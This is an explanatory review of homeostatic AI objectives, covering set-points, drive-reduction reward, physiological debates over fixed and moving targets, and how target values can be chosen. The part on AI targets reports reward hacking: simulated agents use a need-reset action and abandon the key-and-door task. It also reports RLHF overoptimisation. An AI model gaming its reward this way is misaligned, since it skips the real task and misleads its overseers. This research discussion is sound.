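# Choosing set-points for homeostatic AI objectives: fixed and adaptive targets

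## What is a set-point, and how does an agent pursue one?

A homeostatic objective requires a system to keep some quantity, called the controlled variable, near a target value, called the set-point. Too much of the quantity is a failure, just as too little is. Most objectives in artificial intelligence instead require the system to get as much of something as it can, such as points in a game or correct answers in a test. The word "homeostatic" comes from homeostasis, the physiological term for how a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and salt within narrow bounds. A person or some process has to supply the set-point, which can stay fixed or change while the system runs.

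### The thermostat

The household thermostat is the usual first example. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, draws it as a loop. The thermostat compares the room temperature with the desired temperature, or set-point, and works a gas valve. The furnace heats the house, and the thermostat compares the new room temperature with the set-point again. Meanwhile, heat leaks out through the walls. Engineers call an outside influence that pushes the controlled variable off its set-point a disturbance. The University of Illinois' *Control All Around Us* gives opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house as examples.

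According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats follow a simple rule, running the heater at full power below the set-point and switching it off above. A thermostat that followed this rule exactly would switch on and off with every small fluctuation around the set-point, so makers build in a gap. The course notes *Relay Control* describe a heater that comes on once the temperature has fallen a distance d below the set-point, goes off once it has risen d above, and in between stays as it was. In homes, d is typically 0.5 to 1 °F. So even this device has a target range around its set-point, an interval within which every value counts as good enough.

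A thermostat doesn't need to learn, because its one action has one known effect. But a cold animal may have to cross a field to find shelter, and no fixed rule of the form "if cold, heat" describes how to do that.

### Reward as the closing of a gap

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that observes its situation and acts on it) tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. It maximises a weighted sum of all future rewards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

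What earns a reward is a separate matter, and in the standard theory the designer simply decides it in advance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. For living things Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed an answer: a reward is whatever brings the body closer to its set-points. They describe the internal state as a list of variables H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as temperature and glucose, with a set-point h*ᵢ for each. The drive is the distance between the two:

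d(H) = ( Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|^m )^(1/r)

In words: take the gap for each variable, raise it to the power m, add up the results and take the r-th root. With m = r = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the drive it removes:

reward = d(before) − d(after)

Keramati and Gutkin show that if the two exponents satisfy m > r > 1, the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, and a severe shortage of one thing lowers the value of correcting a shortage of another. The agent also avoids gambles, because a rare large deviation is worse than frequent small ones.

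In one example, body temperature is the only variable and m = r, so the drive is the number of degrees off target. The agent can warm or cool itself by one degree.

| State | Action | Reward with target 37 | Reward with target 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | warm by 1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 37 | warm by 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 37 | cool by 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = +1 |

With a target of 37 degrees, warming earns a reward of +1 at 35 degrees and −1 at 37, where it overshoots. If the target changes to 35, warming at 35 degrees earns −1 instead, even though the body, the action and the reward formula stay the same. An agent that had learned to warm itself at 35 degrees would have to unlearn it.

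Warming by one degree from 37 gives a reward of −1 under either target, but only because the drive is the simple distance to the target. If the drive is the squared distance, warming by one degree from temperature h gives a reward of 2(h* − h) − 1, so raising the target by one degree adds 2 to the reward for warming in every state. With this drive, changing the target changes the reward for every action that changes the temperature.

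### What maximising this reward amounts to

An agent that collects rewards for closing gaps might, one would think, learn to open gaps in order to close them. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it does better not to. Write d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps of a path that ends on the set-point. The rewards are d₀ − d₁, then d₁ − d₂, and so on. Weight them by 1, γ, γ² and collect the terms:

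discounted rewards = d₀ − (1 − γ) × (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is the discounted sum of deviations. Because the starting drive d₀ is the same for every path and 1 − γ is positive, maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising discounted deviation.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts at 35 with a target of 37. Going straight up earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Cooling to 34 first and then climbing adds one more positive reward, but the total is only −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.44. Without discounting (γ = 1), both routes earn exactly 2, because the sum depends only on where the path starts and ends. A detour through dangerous states then does not lower the total. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent of this kind must discount future rewards to keep its internal state stable.

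The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner still has to find. In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from a set-point of zero, without knowledge of which direction was better, and let it move one unit up or down at a time. Long runs in the wrong direction were unlikely to begin with, and each step outwards brought a punishment that made the next one less likely. In a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set-point. Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. These results depend largely on the small steps; in a world where one action can do irreparable harm, the agent would not get mild punishments to learn from first.

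In the original model, the internal state also stays constant whenever the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set-point once and then stop acting. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) model an internal state that drifts by itself, as a body burns its food, so the agent has to keep acting to hold it in place. They show that the equivalence still holds in continuous time.

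An agent can act before a deviation occurs. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each bout of cold and learns to shiver at the bell. Shivering early pushes its temperature slightly above the set-point but prevents a larger deviation when the cold arrives. The set-point stays fixed throughout. Biologists disagree about whether real bodies anticipate this way with fixed set-points or by shifting them, which many call allostasis, but it is mathematically possible with a fixed one.

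### Why some researchers want AI systems to have targets

The case for giving artificial systems objectives of this kind rests on what happens without them. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, start from the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is more paperclips and which therefore never has a reason to stop. They propose a reward with a weight wᵢ for each objective:

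reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The best possible score is zero, which the agent gets when every quantity is on target. This formula penalises the state itself, whereas Keramati and Gutkin reward a change of state. With discounting and a fixed target, the equivalence result means that both rewards favour the same behaviour if the drive is the same weighted sum of squares.

On this view, an agent with a target of 100 paperclips should make about 100 and then rest. Squaring each gap between the agent's state and its target should also keep it from neglecting one need in favour of the rest, since a single gap of 4 gives a penalty of 16, while four gaps of 1 give a total of only 4. Eating twice as much, for example, does not make up for having nothing to drink. Pihlakas and Three Laws also predict that such an agent will accept correction more readily. It has little to gain from long-range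 plans built on targets that may change, and once it is on target, it has no strong reason to stop a person from giving it new ones.

These arguments concern what the objective favours, and they leave at least two gaps. A bounded target does not by itself limit the effort an agent spends making sure it has met that target. A machine that must have exactly 100 paperclips could keep building walls around them, each adding less certainty than the last. Pihlakas and Three Laws describe a version of this danger, in which an agent spends limitless resources checking that it is safe. They propose that the checking should have diminishing returns too, and that other objectives should pull the agent away from it. That solution depends on the designer having included the right other objectives.

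The other gap is between the objective and what an agent learns from it. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents small test worlds that illustrate pitfalls for AI agents, including maximising a homeostatic quantity without limit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests a different failure, in which an agent cheats to collect drive-reduction rewards. Its agents had three artificial needs, worth at most 0.75 in total, and a grid-world task: pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. This happened even though the drive-reduction rewards in an episode can never add up to more than the drive at its start, by the same arithmetic as in the equivalence proof.

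Oddly, this outcome did not earn the most reward. On every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more than the cap on the needs, and the best policy used the reset once or twice and still solved the task. A standard learning algorithm failed to find that policy. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, the learner went back to solving the task in every run. These worlds are tiny, but they show that a cap on the reward does not keep a learner on its task.

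### What the designer has to choose

The formulas leave four things open: the controlled variable, the target or target range, the weight and the update rule.

The variable comes first because the agent regulates whatever the formula measures. A thermostat beside a radiator, for example, holds the temperature of that corner rather than the whole room. In the model of Laurencon and colleagues, the agent observes only the difference between its state and its set-point, much as a hungry person feels hunger without knowing the ideal level of glucose. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a target two degrees higher from a body two degrees colder.

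The target can be a single point or a range. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for machines that monitor their own energy, heat and wear, penalizes the agent for leaving a preferred range. If the penalty is zero everywhere inside the range, the agent has no reason to correct small deviations there. A single-point target penalizes every deviation, though a squared penalty is very small near the target.

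The weights set how the agent trades off one objective against another. With squared penalties, a gap of 1 in a variable of weight 4 adds the same penalty as a gap of 2 in a variable of weight 1. The weights can therefore determine which target the agent compromises on when it cannot meet them all.

Rewards from outside the homeostatic formula can also move the effective target. Keramati and Gutkin show this for very tasty food, which they model as a constant bonus T added to the squared-gap reward. If each portion adds K to the internal state, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K). In the temperature example, a bonus of 4 for every degree of warming makes an agent behave as if its target were 39, even though the written target is still 37.

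The update rule says whether and how the target changes during operation. Four regimes cover the possibilities:

- **Fixed.** The target keeps one value for as long as the system runs. Keramati and Gutkin's model works this way.
- **Changed on a schedule.** A heating timer that asks for 20 degrees by day and 16 by night follows a plan that somebody wrote beforehand. The clock moves the target, and nothing the system experiences has any influence on it.
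- **Changed by people.** Somebody turns the dial. Pihlakas and Three Laws want the agent to accept the new value without resisting or reversing it, and also without having prompted the change. They concede that the details still need working out and testing.
- **Changed by the agent.** The system revises its own target in the light of what happens to it. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) presents simulated agents that adjust their target set-points in this way as their surroundings change.

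Real systems mix these, as when a household overrides its heating timer on a cold evening. Only in the last regime does the agent's own behaviour affect the target it is scored against. Suppose the update rule moves the target halfway towards the present state at each step. If an agent stays at 35 degrees with a target of 37, its target falls to 36 after one step, and its drive drops from 2 to 1 without any warming. If the designer computes d(before) with the old target and d(after) with the new one, the agent receives a reward of +1 for staying at 35 degrees. Using one target for both terms removes that reward, but the agent still has less reason to warm itself than before. The equivalence proof does not cover this case, because it requires a fixed set-point.

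Neither formula produces a target. The value h* is an input, and the mathematics of drive works equally well whether it is 37 or 35. Keramati and Gutkin list the fixed set-point among the assumptions that later work could relax, and suggest that a set-point that adapts to experience might explain drug tolerance, and with it addiction and obesity.

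## Do living bodies have fixed set-points?

The fixed set-point in Keramati and Gutkin's model matches a common textbook picture of the body, in which temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar each have one correct value. Physiologists have disputed that picture for decades. They disagree about whether the value a body defends can change, and about whether the body holds a target value at all.

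### Where the fixed set-point came from

Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist, argued that higher animals can live in changing surroundings because their organs keep the internal environment stable. Walter Cannon, an American physiologist, named this homeostasis in the 1920s. According to Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, neither man thought the body holds a variable at one unchanging value. Bernard's word *fixité* meant stability, but later readers mistook it for constancy. Cannon chose "homeo-" (similar) over "homo-" (the same) and wrote of a range within which a value could vary. However, he also used the word "constancy" in his 1929 postulates, reprinted in *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* (Lee, 2019), which gives some support to the stricter reading.

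The idea of a set-point came from engineering. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, used the thermostat as a model of the body. *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025) points out that a thermostat's user supplies its set-point. A body has no such user, but biologists who adopted the model looked for a stored set-point behind every steady quantity, and for something that compares it with the current value.

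### Allostasis

While canvassing in African-American communities as a social activist in the 1960s, the neuroscientist Peter Sterling noticed many people with limps or drooping faces, which are common after a stroke. High blood pressure was widespread there. Lee describes how Sterling later connected this with studies linking social disruption to chronic disease, and with experiments in which primates' blood pressure rose when they had to pay sustained attention. In 1988 Sterling and Eyer proposed the term allostasis, meaning stability through change. On their account, the brain predicts what the body will need, adjusts the levels the body defends to match, and coordinates the organs to reach them.

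When a patient has chronic high blood pressure, a physician who assumes a fixed set-point looks for a fault in the heart, vessels or kidneys. The review *Allostasis* instead proposes that the brain keeps expecting to need higher pressure, so the kidneys retain salt and water, the blood vessels tighten and the appetite for salt rises. On this account, treatment should reduce the demands on the person so that the brain lowers its prediction. Lee adds that about 95% of people with high blood pressure have no identifiable local cause. This is consistent with Sterling and Eyer's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because an undiscovered cause may still be local.

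Fever is a clearer case of a changed target. Early in an infection, a person at a normal 37 degrees shivers and looks for blankets. Their body temperature rises, and the body then defends the higher level.

The evidence is mixed on whether the daily rise and fall of body temperature is another moving set-point, as biologists often suggest. Ramsay and Woods report an argument by Refinetti (2010) that an animal's internal clock raises and lowers its temperature by changing heat production and heat loss, while the animal's behaviour dampens the swing. If the clock simply moved one set-point shared by behaviour and these internal processes, behaviour should reinforce the swing.

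### The critics' case

Day (2005) argues in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry* that the concept of allostasis arose largely from misunderstandings of homeostasis, and that homeostasis, read accurately, already provides what allostasis offers. The history partly supports this. Ramsay and Woods note that the physiologist Harold Hammel and others had built an adjustable set-point into homeostatic models about 25 years before Sterling and Eyer declared that homeostasis lacked one.

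A body can also anticipate a change without moving its set-point. When a person steps into the cold, sensors in the skin trigger heat production and narrow the blood vessels before the core temperature changes. An animal that expects a meal releases insulin beforehand, which blunts the later rise in blood sugar. In both cases the response comes early and the set-point can stay the same, as it did for Yoshida's simulated animal that shivered at a bell. Cannon never discussed learned anticipation, but Ramsay and Woods see no reason homeostasis should exclude it.

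These arguments do not count against the example of fever. The critics do not deny that defended levels move, so much of the dispute is about whether this movement needs a new theory. In 1990 the biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky offered a more modest term, rheostasis, for regulation around a shifting level. The body defends a value at any one moment, but that value changes over time. For example, some animals build up and defend larger fat stores before they migrate or hibernate. According to *Kinorhesis* (2025), rheostasis refers to normal changes, such as daily and yearly rhythms, rather than to disease. Mrosovsky allowed the word to be used as a description, without any claim about the mechanism.

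### Forced or regulated?

A change in a variable doesn't necessarily mean that its set-point has changed. Suppose two people both have a temperature of 38 degrees, one because the room is overheated and the other because of an infection that is raising it to 39. Ramsay and Woods credit the physiologist Christopher Gordon with distinguishing "forced" changes, in which something pushes the variable away from its defended level, from "regulated" changes, in which the defended level itself has moved. The person in the hot room sweats and looks for shade, while the person with the fever shivers and looks for warmth. If both were cooled to 37, only the feverish person's body would resist the change.

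Fever and overheating can produce the same thermometer reading, so only the body's response distinguishes them. Similarly, stress might raise blood pressure while the body works to lower it, or the body might be defending a higher level. Sterling and Eyer's account requires that the body defend the higher level, which a record of high readings cannot establish.

The test works well when all the responses act in the same direction, but sometimes they don't. In 1973 Carlisle and Ingram experimented on the spinal cord and the hypothalamus, a control region of the brain, in pigs. They warmed one while cooling the other, which triggered warming and cooling responses at once. Armadillos in air at −5 °C shivered so hard that their temperature rose up to 3 degrees above normal. In a later experiment, the rise lasted through three hours of exposure. A raised set-point could explain this, but Ramsay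 and Woods prefer the explanation that cold sensors near the skin keep driving heat production, the warming core may trigger responses that shed heat, and the temperature settles where the two balance.

They argue that regulation generally works through separate loops, each with its own sensor and threshold, which act on the same variable and together bring it to a "balance point". The body behaves as if it had a set-point, even during a fever, when most of the loops act to warm it, but no central controller compares its temperature with 37 °C.

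Ramsay and Woods redefine allostasis as disordered regulation, in which responses overshoot, persist after their cause has gone or work against each other. Some researchers explain addiction along these lines. Ramsay and Woods call their proposal speculative. Sterling and Eyer had meant nearly the opposite, an efficient adjustment to expected demands, so two studies that report "allostasis" may be reporting different things.

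### One equation, two descriptions

Even with a complete model of a controller, it can be a matter of choice whether its set-point moves. Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, study a cell chemical A that drains away at a varying rate. A second chemical, E, brings in more A to compensate. Cells make E at a constant rate k and break it down faster when A is plentiful:

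change in E = k − V × E/(M + E) × A/(K + A)

V is the maximum rate of breakdown, K sets how sensitive the breakdown is to A, and M sets how much E it takes for the breakdown machinery to run near full capacity. When E has stopped changing, the right-hand side is zero, so

A/(K + A) = (k/V) × (M + E)/E

If M is zero, E cancels out. With k = 1, V = 2 and K = 10, A then always settles at 10, however fast it drains away. If M is 1 instead, the level of A depends on E. A settles at 30 when the drain is small and requires E = 2, and at 15 when the drain is larger and requires E = 5.

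One can describe this system as a controller with a fixed set-point of 10 and an error that varies with the disturbance, as Risvoll and colleagues did for such systems in earlier work. They now recommend describing it as a controller with a variable set-point and no lasting error. Both descriptions predict the same levels of A. The variable level also saves effort, because A drains more slowly when there is less of it, so the controller has less to replace than if it held A at the higher level.

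Physiologists have disagreed about whether the body's sodium has a fixed set-point. Hollenberg held that it does, and that the set-point is the sodium level when a person eats no salt, while Bonventre and Leaf argued for regulation without one. Risvoll and colleagues show that a variable set-point can account for measured changes in blood sodium, but this does not rule out Hollenberg's view.

### Body weight and the settling point

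Researchers dispute whether body weight has a set-point at all, because weight might stay steady without one. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules of energy in a year and gains half a kilogram. The energy he eats therefore exceeds the energy he uses by only 0.27%, or about one cup of milky coffee a day. Many people have concluded that the body must contain a very precise controller.

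A body can return to the same weight after a disturbance without having a set-point. Suppose a man eats 14 megajoules a day and each kilogram of his body burns 0.175 megajoules a day. At 80 kilograms, he burns exactly what he eats. If illness brings him down to 75, he burns less than he eats and regains the weight. If he starts eating 5% more, he climbs to 84 and stays there. His weight has a settling point, an equilibrium that follows from his habits and physiology, and no part of him stores the number 80. Geary (2018), in *Ingestive Classics*, traces the idea to a 1977 thought experiment by Wirtshafter and Davis that used negative feedback without a set-point.

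Both models predict that weight lost on a diet comes back, but they differ on how fast. Speakman and colleagues report that people who undereat or overeat also change how much energy they burn, so they lose or gain less than a passive system would and return to their old weight faster. The hormone leptin, which fat tissue produces, is a plausible signal for a set-point system, and people with a defective leptin gene eat enormous amounts and become very obese.

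The set-point model is harder to reconcile with the spread of obesity since the 1980s. People tend to gain weight after marrying or going to college, and children who watch more television are heavier. Defenders can reply that the set-point has shifted, but Speakman and colleagues object that if it responds to all of this, "it is not a 'set' point". Their objection is strong if the shift is proposed only after the weight has changed, but weaker if the shift follows a stated rule, which can be tested. For example, *Fatness and fitness* (2016), an evolutionary analysis, predicts that the level of reserves at which an animal should start seeking more food varies with the season and the food supply.

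Speakman and colleagues also discuss a compromise, the dual intervention point model, in which weight drifts between a lower and an upper limit and the body defends only those limits. The review *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) found no consensus among the three models, all of which came from animal data.

### Variables that the body lets go

The blue crab's salt balance has something like this kind of limit. As the salinity of the surrounding water falls from that of full seawater (35 parts per thousand) to about 27, the crab's blood becomes more dilute too. Below 27, the crab partly resists further dilution, and in fresh water its blood is 55% as concentrated as in the sea. It can live in fresh water for days or weeks but cannot reproduce there.

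Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, collect many such cases and conclude that tight regulation around a steady value is far from universal. Animals, including humans, control some variables closely while others vary widely or go unregulated for a time. Burggren and Wang attribute the impression that tight regulation is universal partly to which animals are studied, since nearly 80% of the roughly 440,000 publications they found on homeostasis deal wholly or partly with mammals.

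Burggren and Wang argue that most of this variation is healthy, and that natural selection may have favoured it because constant control uses energy. Inside cells, halving the random variation in a regulated molecule takes at least 16 times as many control molecules, according to *Generic model for biological regulation* (Vihinen, Casadio and Nair, 2022). Burggren and Wang concede that their evolutionary explanation is speculative. They also say that nobody has yet specified how an experiment would distinguish a variable that the body has stopped controlling from one that it has failed to control.

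### Stored targets and apparent ones

Physiologists have looked for a stored set-point in the body, but an engineer who writes a target of 37 into a program already has one. If the system sits at 39, the engineer can check whether the stored target is still 37 instead of inferring whether it has moved. The system may still not behave as the stored number suggests. A controller like that of Risvoll and colleagues can have parameters that imply a set-point of 10 but settle at 15, and in Keramati and Gutkin's model, adding a bonus to the reward can shift the effective target.

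Other artificial systems may contain no such number. A trained controller might hold a quantity steady only because its learned responses happen to balance there. Researchers can then apply Gordon's test as they would to an animal, by pushing the quantity away from its steady level and seeing which responses oppose the push. A few pushes would not show how the controller behaves in untested conditions.

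The biologist F. Eugene Yates objected in 1996, in a passage that Ramsay and Woods quote, that machine models of the body reflect only their designers' intentions. The same objection applies to simulated agents with allostatic targets, since their success shows that a moving target can work but not that bodies use one. Whether a target is stored or only apparent also affects how a system can be corrected. An engineer can overwrite a stored target. An apparent target is a balance point produced by separate responses, and Ramsay and Woods advise physicians to alter those responses because the body has no central value to reset. An engineer would have to do the same with a trained controller that has no stored target.

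## Where can an AI system's target values come from?

A household sets its own thermostat, and natural selection shaped the levels a body maintains. Designers can set an AI system's target values in four ways: write the numbers themselves, run a search that selects them, infer them from how people respond, or derive them from what the system needs to keep running. Each method relies on an earlier judgement about what is good, which is easier to see when a designer types in a number than when a search or a model produces it.

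### Designers write the numbers

In most homeostatic agents, researchers set the targets by hand. Yoshida and Man (2025) did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* to study when simulated agents share food. In one of their worlds, each agent's energy has a set-point of 0. Energy falls by 0.003 at every step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The drive is the squared distance of energy from 0, and a run ends when either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

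Only one agent, the Possessor, can reach the food. It can eat a portion or carry it to its partner. A Possessor whose drive depended on its own energy alone did not learn to share, and letting it observe the partner's energy made no difference. It shared only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The size of the weight can determine whether the Possessor shares. Suppose the Possessor's energy is −0.4 and the partner's is −0.8. Eating would lower the Possessor's drive by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. With a weight of 0.5, handing the food over would lower it by 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.49) = 0.075, so sharing is slightly better. With a weight of 0.4, sharing would lower it by only 0.06, so eating would be better.

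Yoshida and Man write that homeostatic parameters are "not arbitrarily defined", because an agent's viability depends on them. This is true of animals, but in the simulation they also chose the limits of −1 and 1 that determine what is viable, and the weight of 0.5 reflects a judgment about how much one agent should care for another. Anyone can find and change numbers like these, but a wrong one can be harmful, and the method doesn't check whether they are right.

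### A search selects them

A designer who cannot name a good number may still recognise a good result. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem, the optimal reward problem. It starts with a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which gives a score to the agent's whole history h. The optimal reward function is

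r* = the r for which the average of F(h) over the environments is highest

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r. The agent itself never learns from F. Similarly, an animal eats because it is hungry and not because it is counting its descendants.

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's main example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing directly, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst.

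The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely ate. A perfect learner could work out that it must drink in order to eat, but an agent with only one lifetime to learn does better if thirst is penalised from the start.

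The search can also select rewards for things that have no immediate use. In another experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents therefore learned to open boxes that were still empty, and could eat as soon as food arrived.

The search in the hunger example found a weight on thirst, but a search for set-points would work the same way, by trying many values and keeping the one with the highest score. The result depends on everything that went into the search. If thirst returned more slowly, or the agent learned faster, 0.04 might no longer be best. Singh and colleagues also chose the fitness function, the environments and the list of candidates, so they decided that eating was the measure of success.

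*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection. It simulates agents that inherit reward functions from their parents, with no central procedure to rank the agents. The researchers still write the rules for birth and death, which make each agent's chances of reproducing and dying depend on its age and energy. Rewards that help a population grow should therefore spread.

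### Inferring a safe limit from human feelings

In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) propose basing targets on how people react when an AI system repeats an action. Their method covers actions that do good in small amounts and harm in large ones, a pattern called hormesis. Coffee may be an example. They cite an analysis of 12 observational studies in which the risk of depression was lower for people who drank up to 600 ml a day and higher for people who drank more.

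The model builds on a psychological theory in which a pleasant event sets off a brief good feeling, followed by a weaker bad one that lasts longer. If the events are far apart, the bad feeling fades in between. If they come in quick succession, the bad feelings accumulate. Henry and colleagues treat each repetition like a dose of a drug. For an action repeated f times a minute without end, their equation and default values give

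net effect = (50f)² / (1 + (50f)²) − 3 × (250f)² / (c² + (250f)²)

The first term is the benefit and the second is the harm. The number multiplying f is five times as large in the harm term because the bad feeling clears five times more slowly. The constant c sets how much of the bad feeling has to build up before the harm reaches half its maximum.

Their example is a machine that makes paperclips for an office of ten people, who need 0.015 a minute, or roughly one an hour. With c = 12.4, the equation gives these values:

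| Paperclips per minute | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.015 | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 0.025 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.030 | 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The net effect peaks at 0.015, which becomes the target, and falls to zero at about 0.025, which becomes the limit. In a second version, the office needs a single batch of five paperclips, and the model gives a peak of 5 and a limit of 12.

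Henry and colleagues list c as 9.2 for the steady supply and 12.4 for the batch. But their equation gives the target of 0.015 and the limit of 0.025 only when c is 12.4, so they seem to have swapped the two values. With 9.2, the target would be about 0.006 and the limit about 0.009. Lowering c by a quarter therefore cuts the limit by almost two-thirds.

This sensitivity would matter less if c came from measurements. But Henry and colleagues decided how many paperclips the office needed, then adjusted c until the curve peaked at that number. The target was therefore an input, and the example contains no data about human feelings. The limit is an output, but it depends on other constants that they left at their default values. To infer the target and the limit from people, researchers would have to measure how quickly good and bad feelings fade. Henry and colleagues suggest repeated mood surveys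 and brain scans, and note that little research of this kind exists.

Even with good data, the method assumes that pleasure and displeasure can stand in for what people value. An action that is unpleasant from the start gets a limit of zero, so the system should never do it. That would rule out a useful but unwelcome warning. Henry and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem and hope to add social, legal and ethical considerations to the model, but these would also need numbers.

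### Inferring how high a score should go

Language models already learn from human responses on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) attributes to noise in the human labels and randomness in training.

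Optimising too hard for a reward model's score can make an AI system's answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough real judgements would have been expensive. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised answers for the second model's score. Beyond a certain point, the gold model's score fell as the second model's score rose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the symptoms of overoptimisation in chatbots.

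Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set targets for rewards based on where a separate evaluation score peaked. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two automatic scores as rewards, one for how closely the wording matched a reference reply and one for whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained the model on either reward alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell, and they called the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so they estimated the pair by fitting a surface to the results of all the runs.

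The version that did best at the end of training kept the language model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding both scores at their proxy points. Its objective is homeostatic because each score has a weight that rises while the score is below its target and falls while the score is above it, becoming negative if necessary.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried penalising the squared distance from the same two targets, the formula that Pihlakas and Three Laws recommend. It produced worse conversations. They think this is probably because the squared penalty has fixed weights, while the other version adjusts its weights during training. Setting the targets 10% lower made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score, and setting them 10% higher pushed the scores past the point where they were useful.

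Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. A variant needed only one run, during which a search algorithm adjusted the targets based on the evaluation score. Both approaches need some access to what the reward model is supposed to predict. In these experiments that was an average of other automatic measures of text quality, so the targets didn't draw on any person's opinion of the conversations. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a well-funded project could occasionally pause training to ask human judges.

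Later methods choose their thresholds in different ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes estimating the turning point several times for a single learned reward model and keeping the most conservative value. *L3Ms* (2024) sets the constraints to suit a particular application's preferences. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), someone sets minimum requirements for some objectives, and the language model optimises the others. Such a minimum is satisficing because any value above it is good enough, but it has no upper limit to stop a score from rising past the point where it is meaningful.

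All these methods also depend on a judgement about whose responses count. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), RLHF reward models rest on an implicit assumption that everyone has the same preferences. If half of users want 100-word answers and the other half want 500-word answers, a target of 300 words may match the average without suiting anyone.

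### Deriving targets from survival

Some researchers hope that a system's own vulnerability can supply its targets. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from the facts that the world can damage living things and that living things break down unless they act to prevent it. In the paper, a terminal state is one in which an agent can never act again. On this view, an agent should regulate whatever keeps it away from terminal states.

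Suppose Yoshida and Man's energy limits of −1 and 1 were a robot's physical limits, and its energy supply could fail for up to 400 steps. At 0.003 units a step, the robot would use 1.2 units during the longest shortage, so it would need an energy level of at least 0.2 when the shortage began. Survival then requires a target between 0.2 and 1, which excludes Yoshida and Man's set-point of 0 but leaves more than one possible value. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, similarly argue that, because bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive is more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise.

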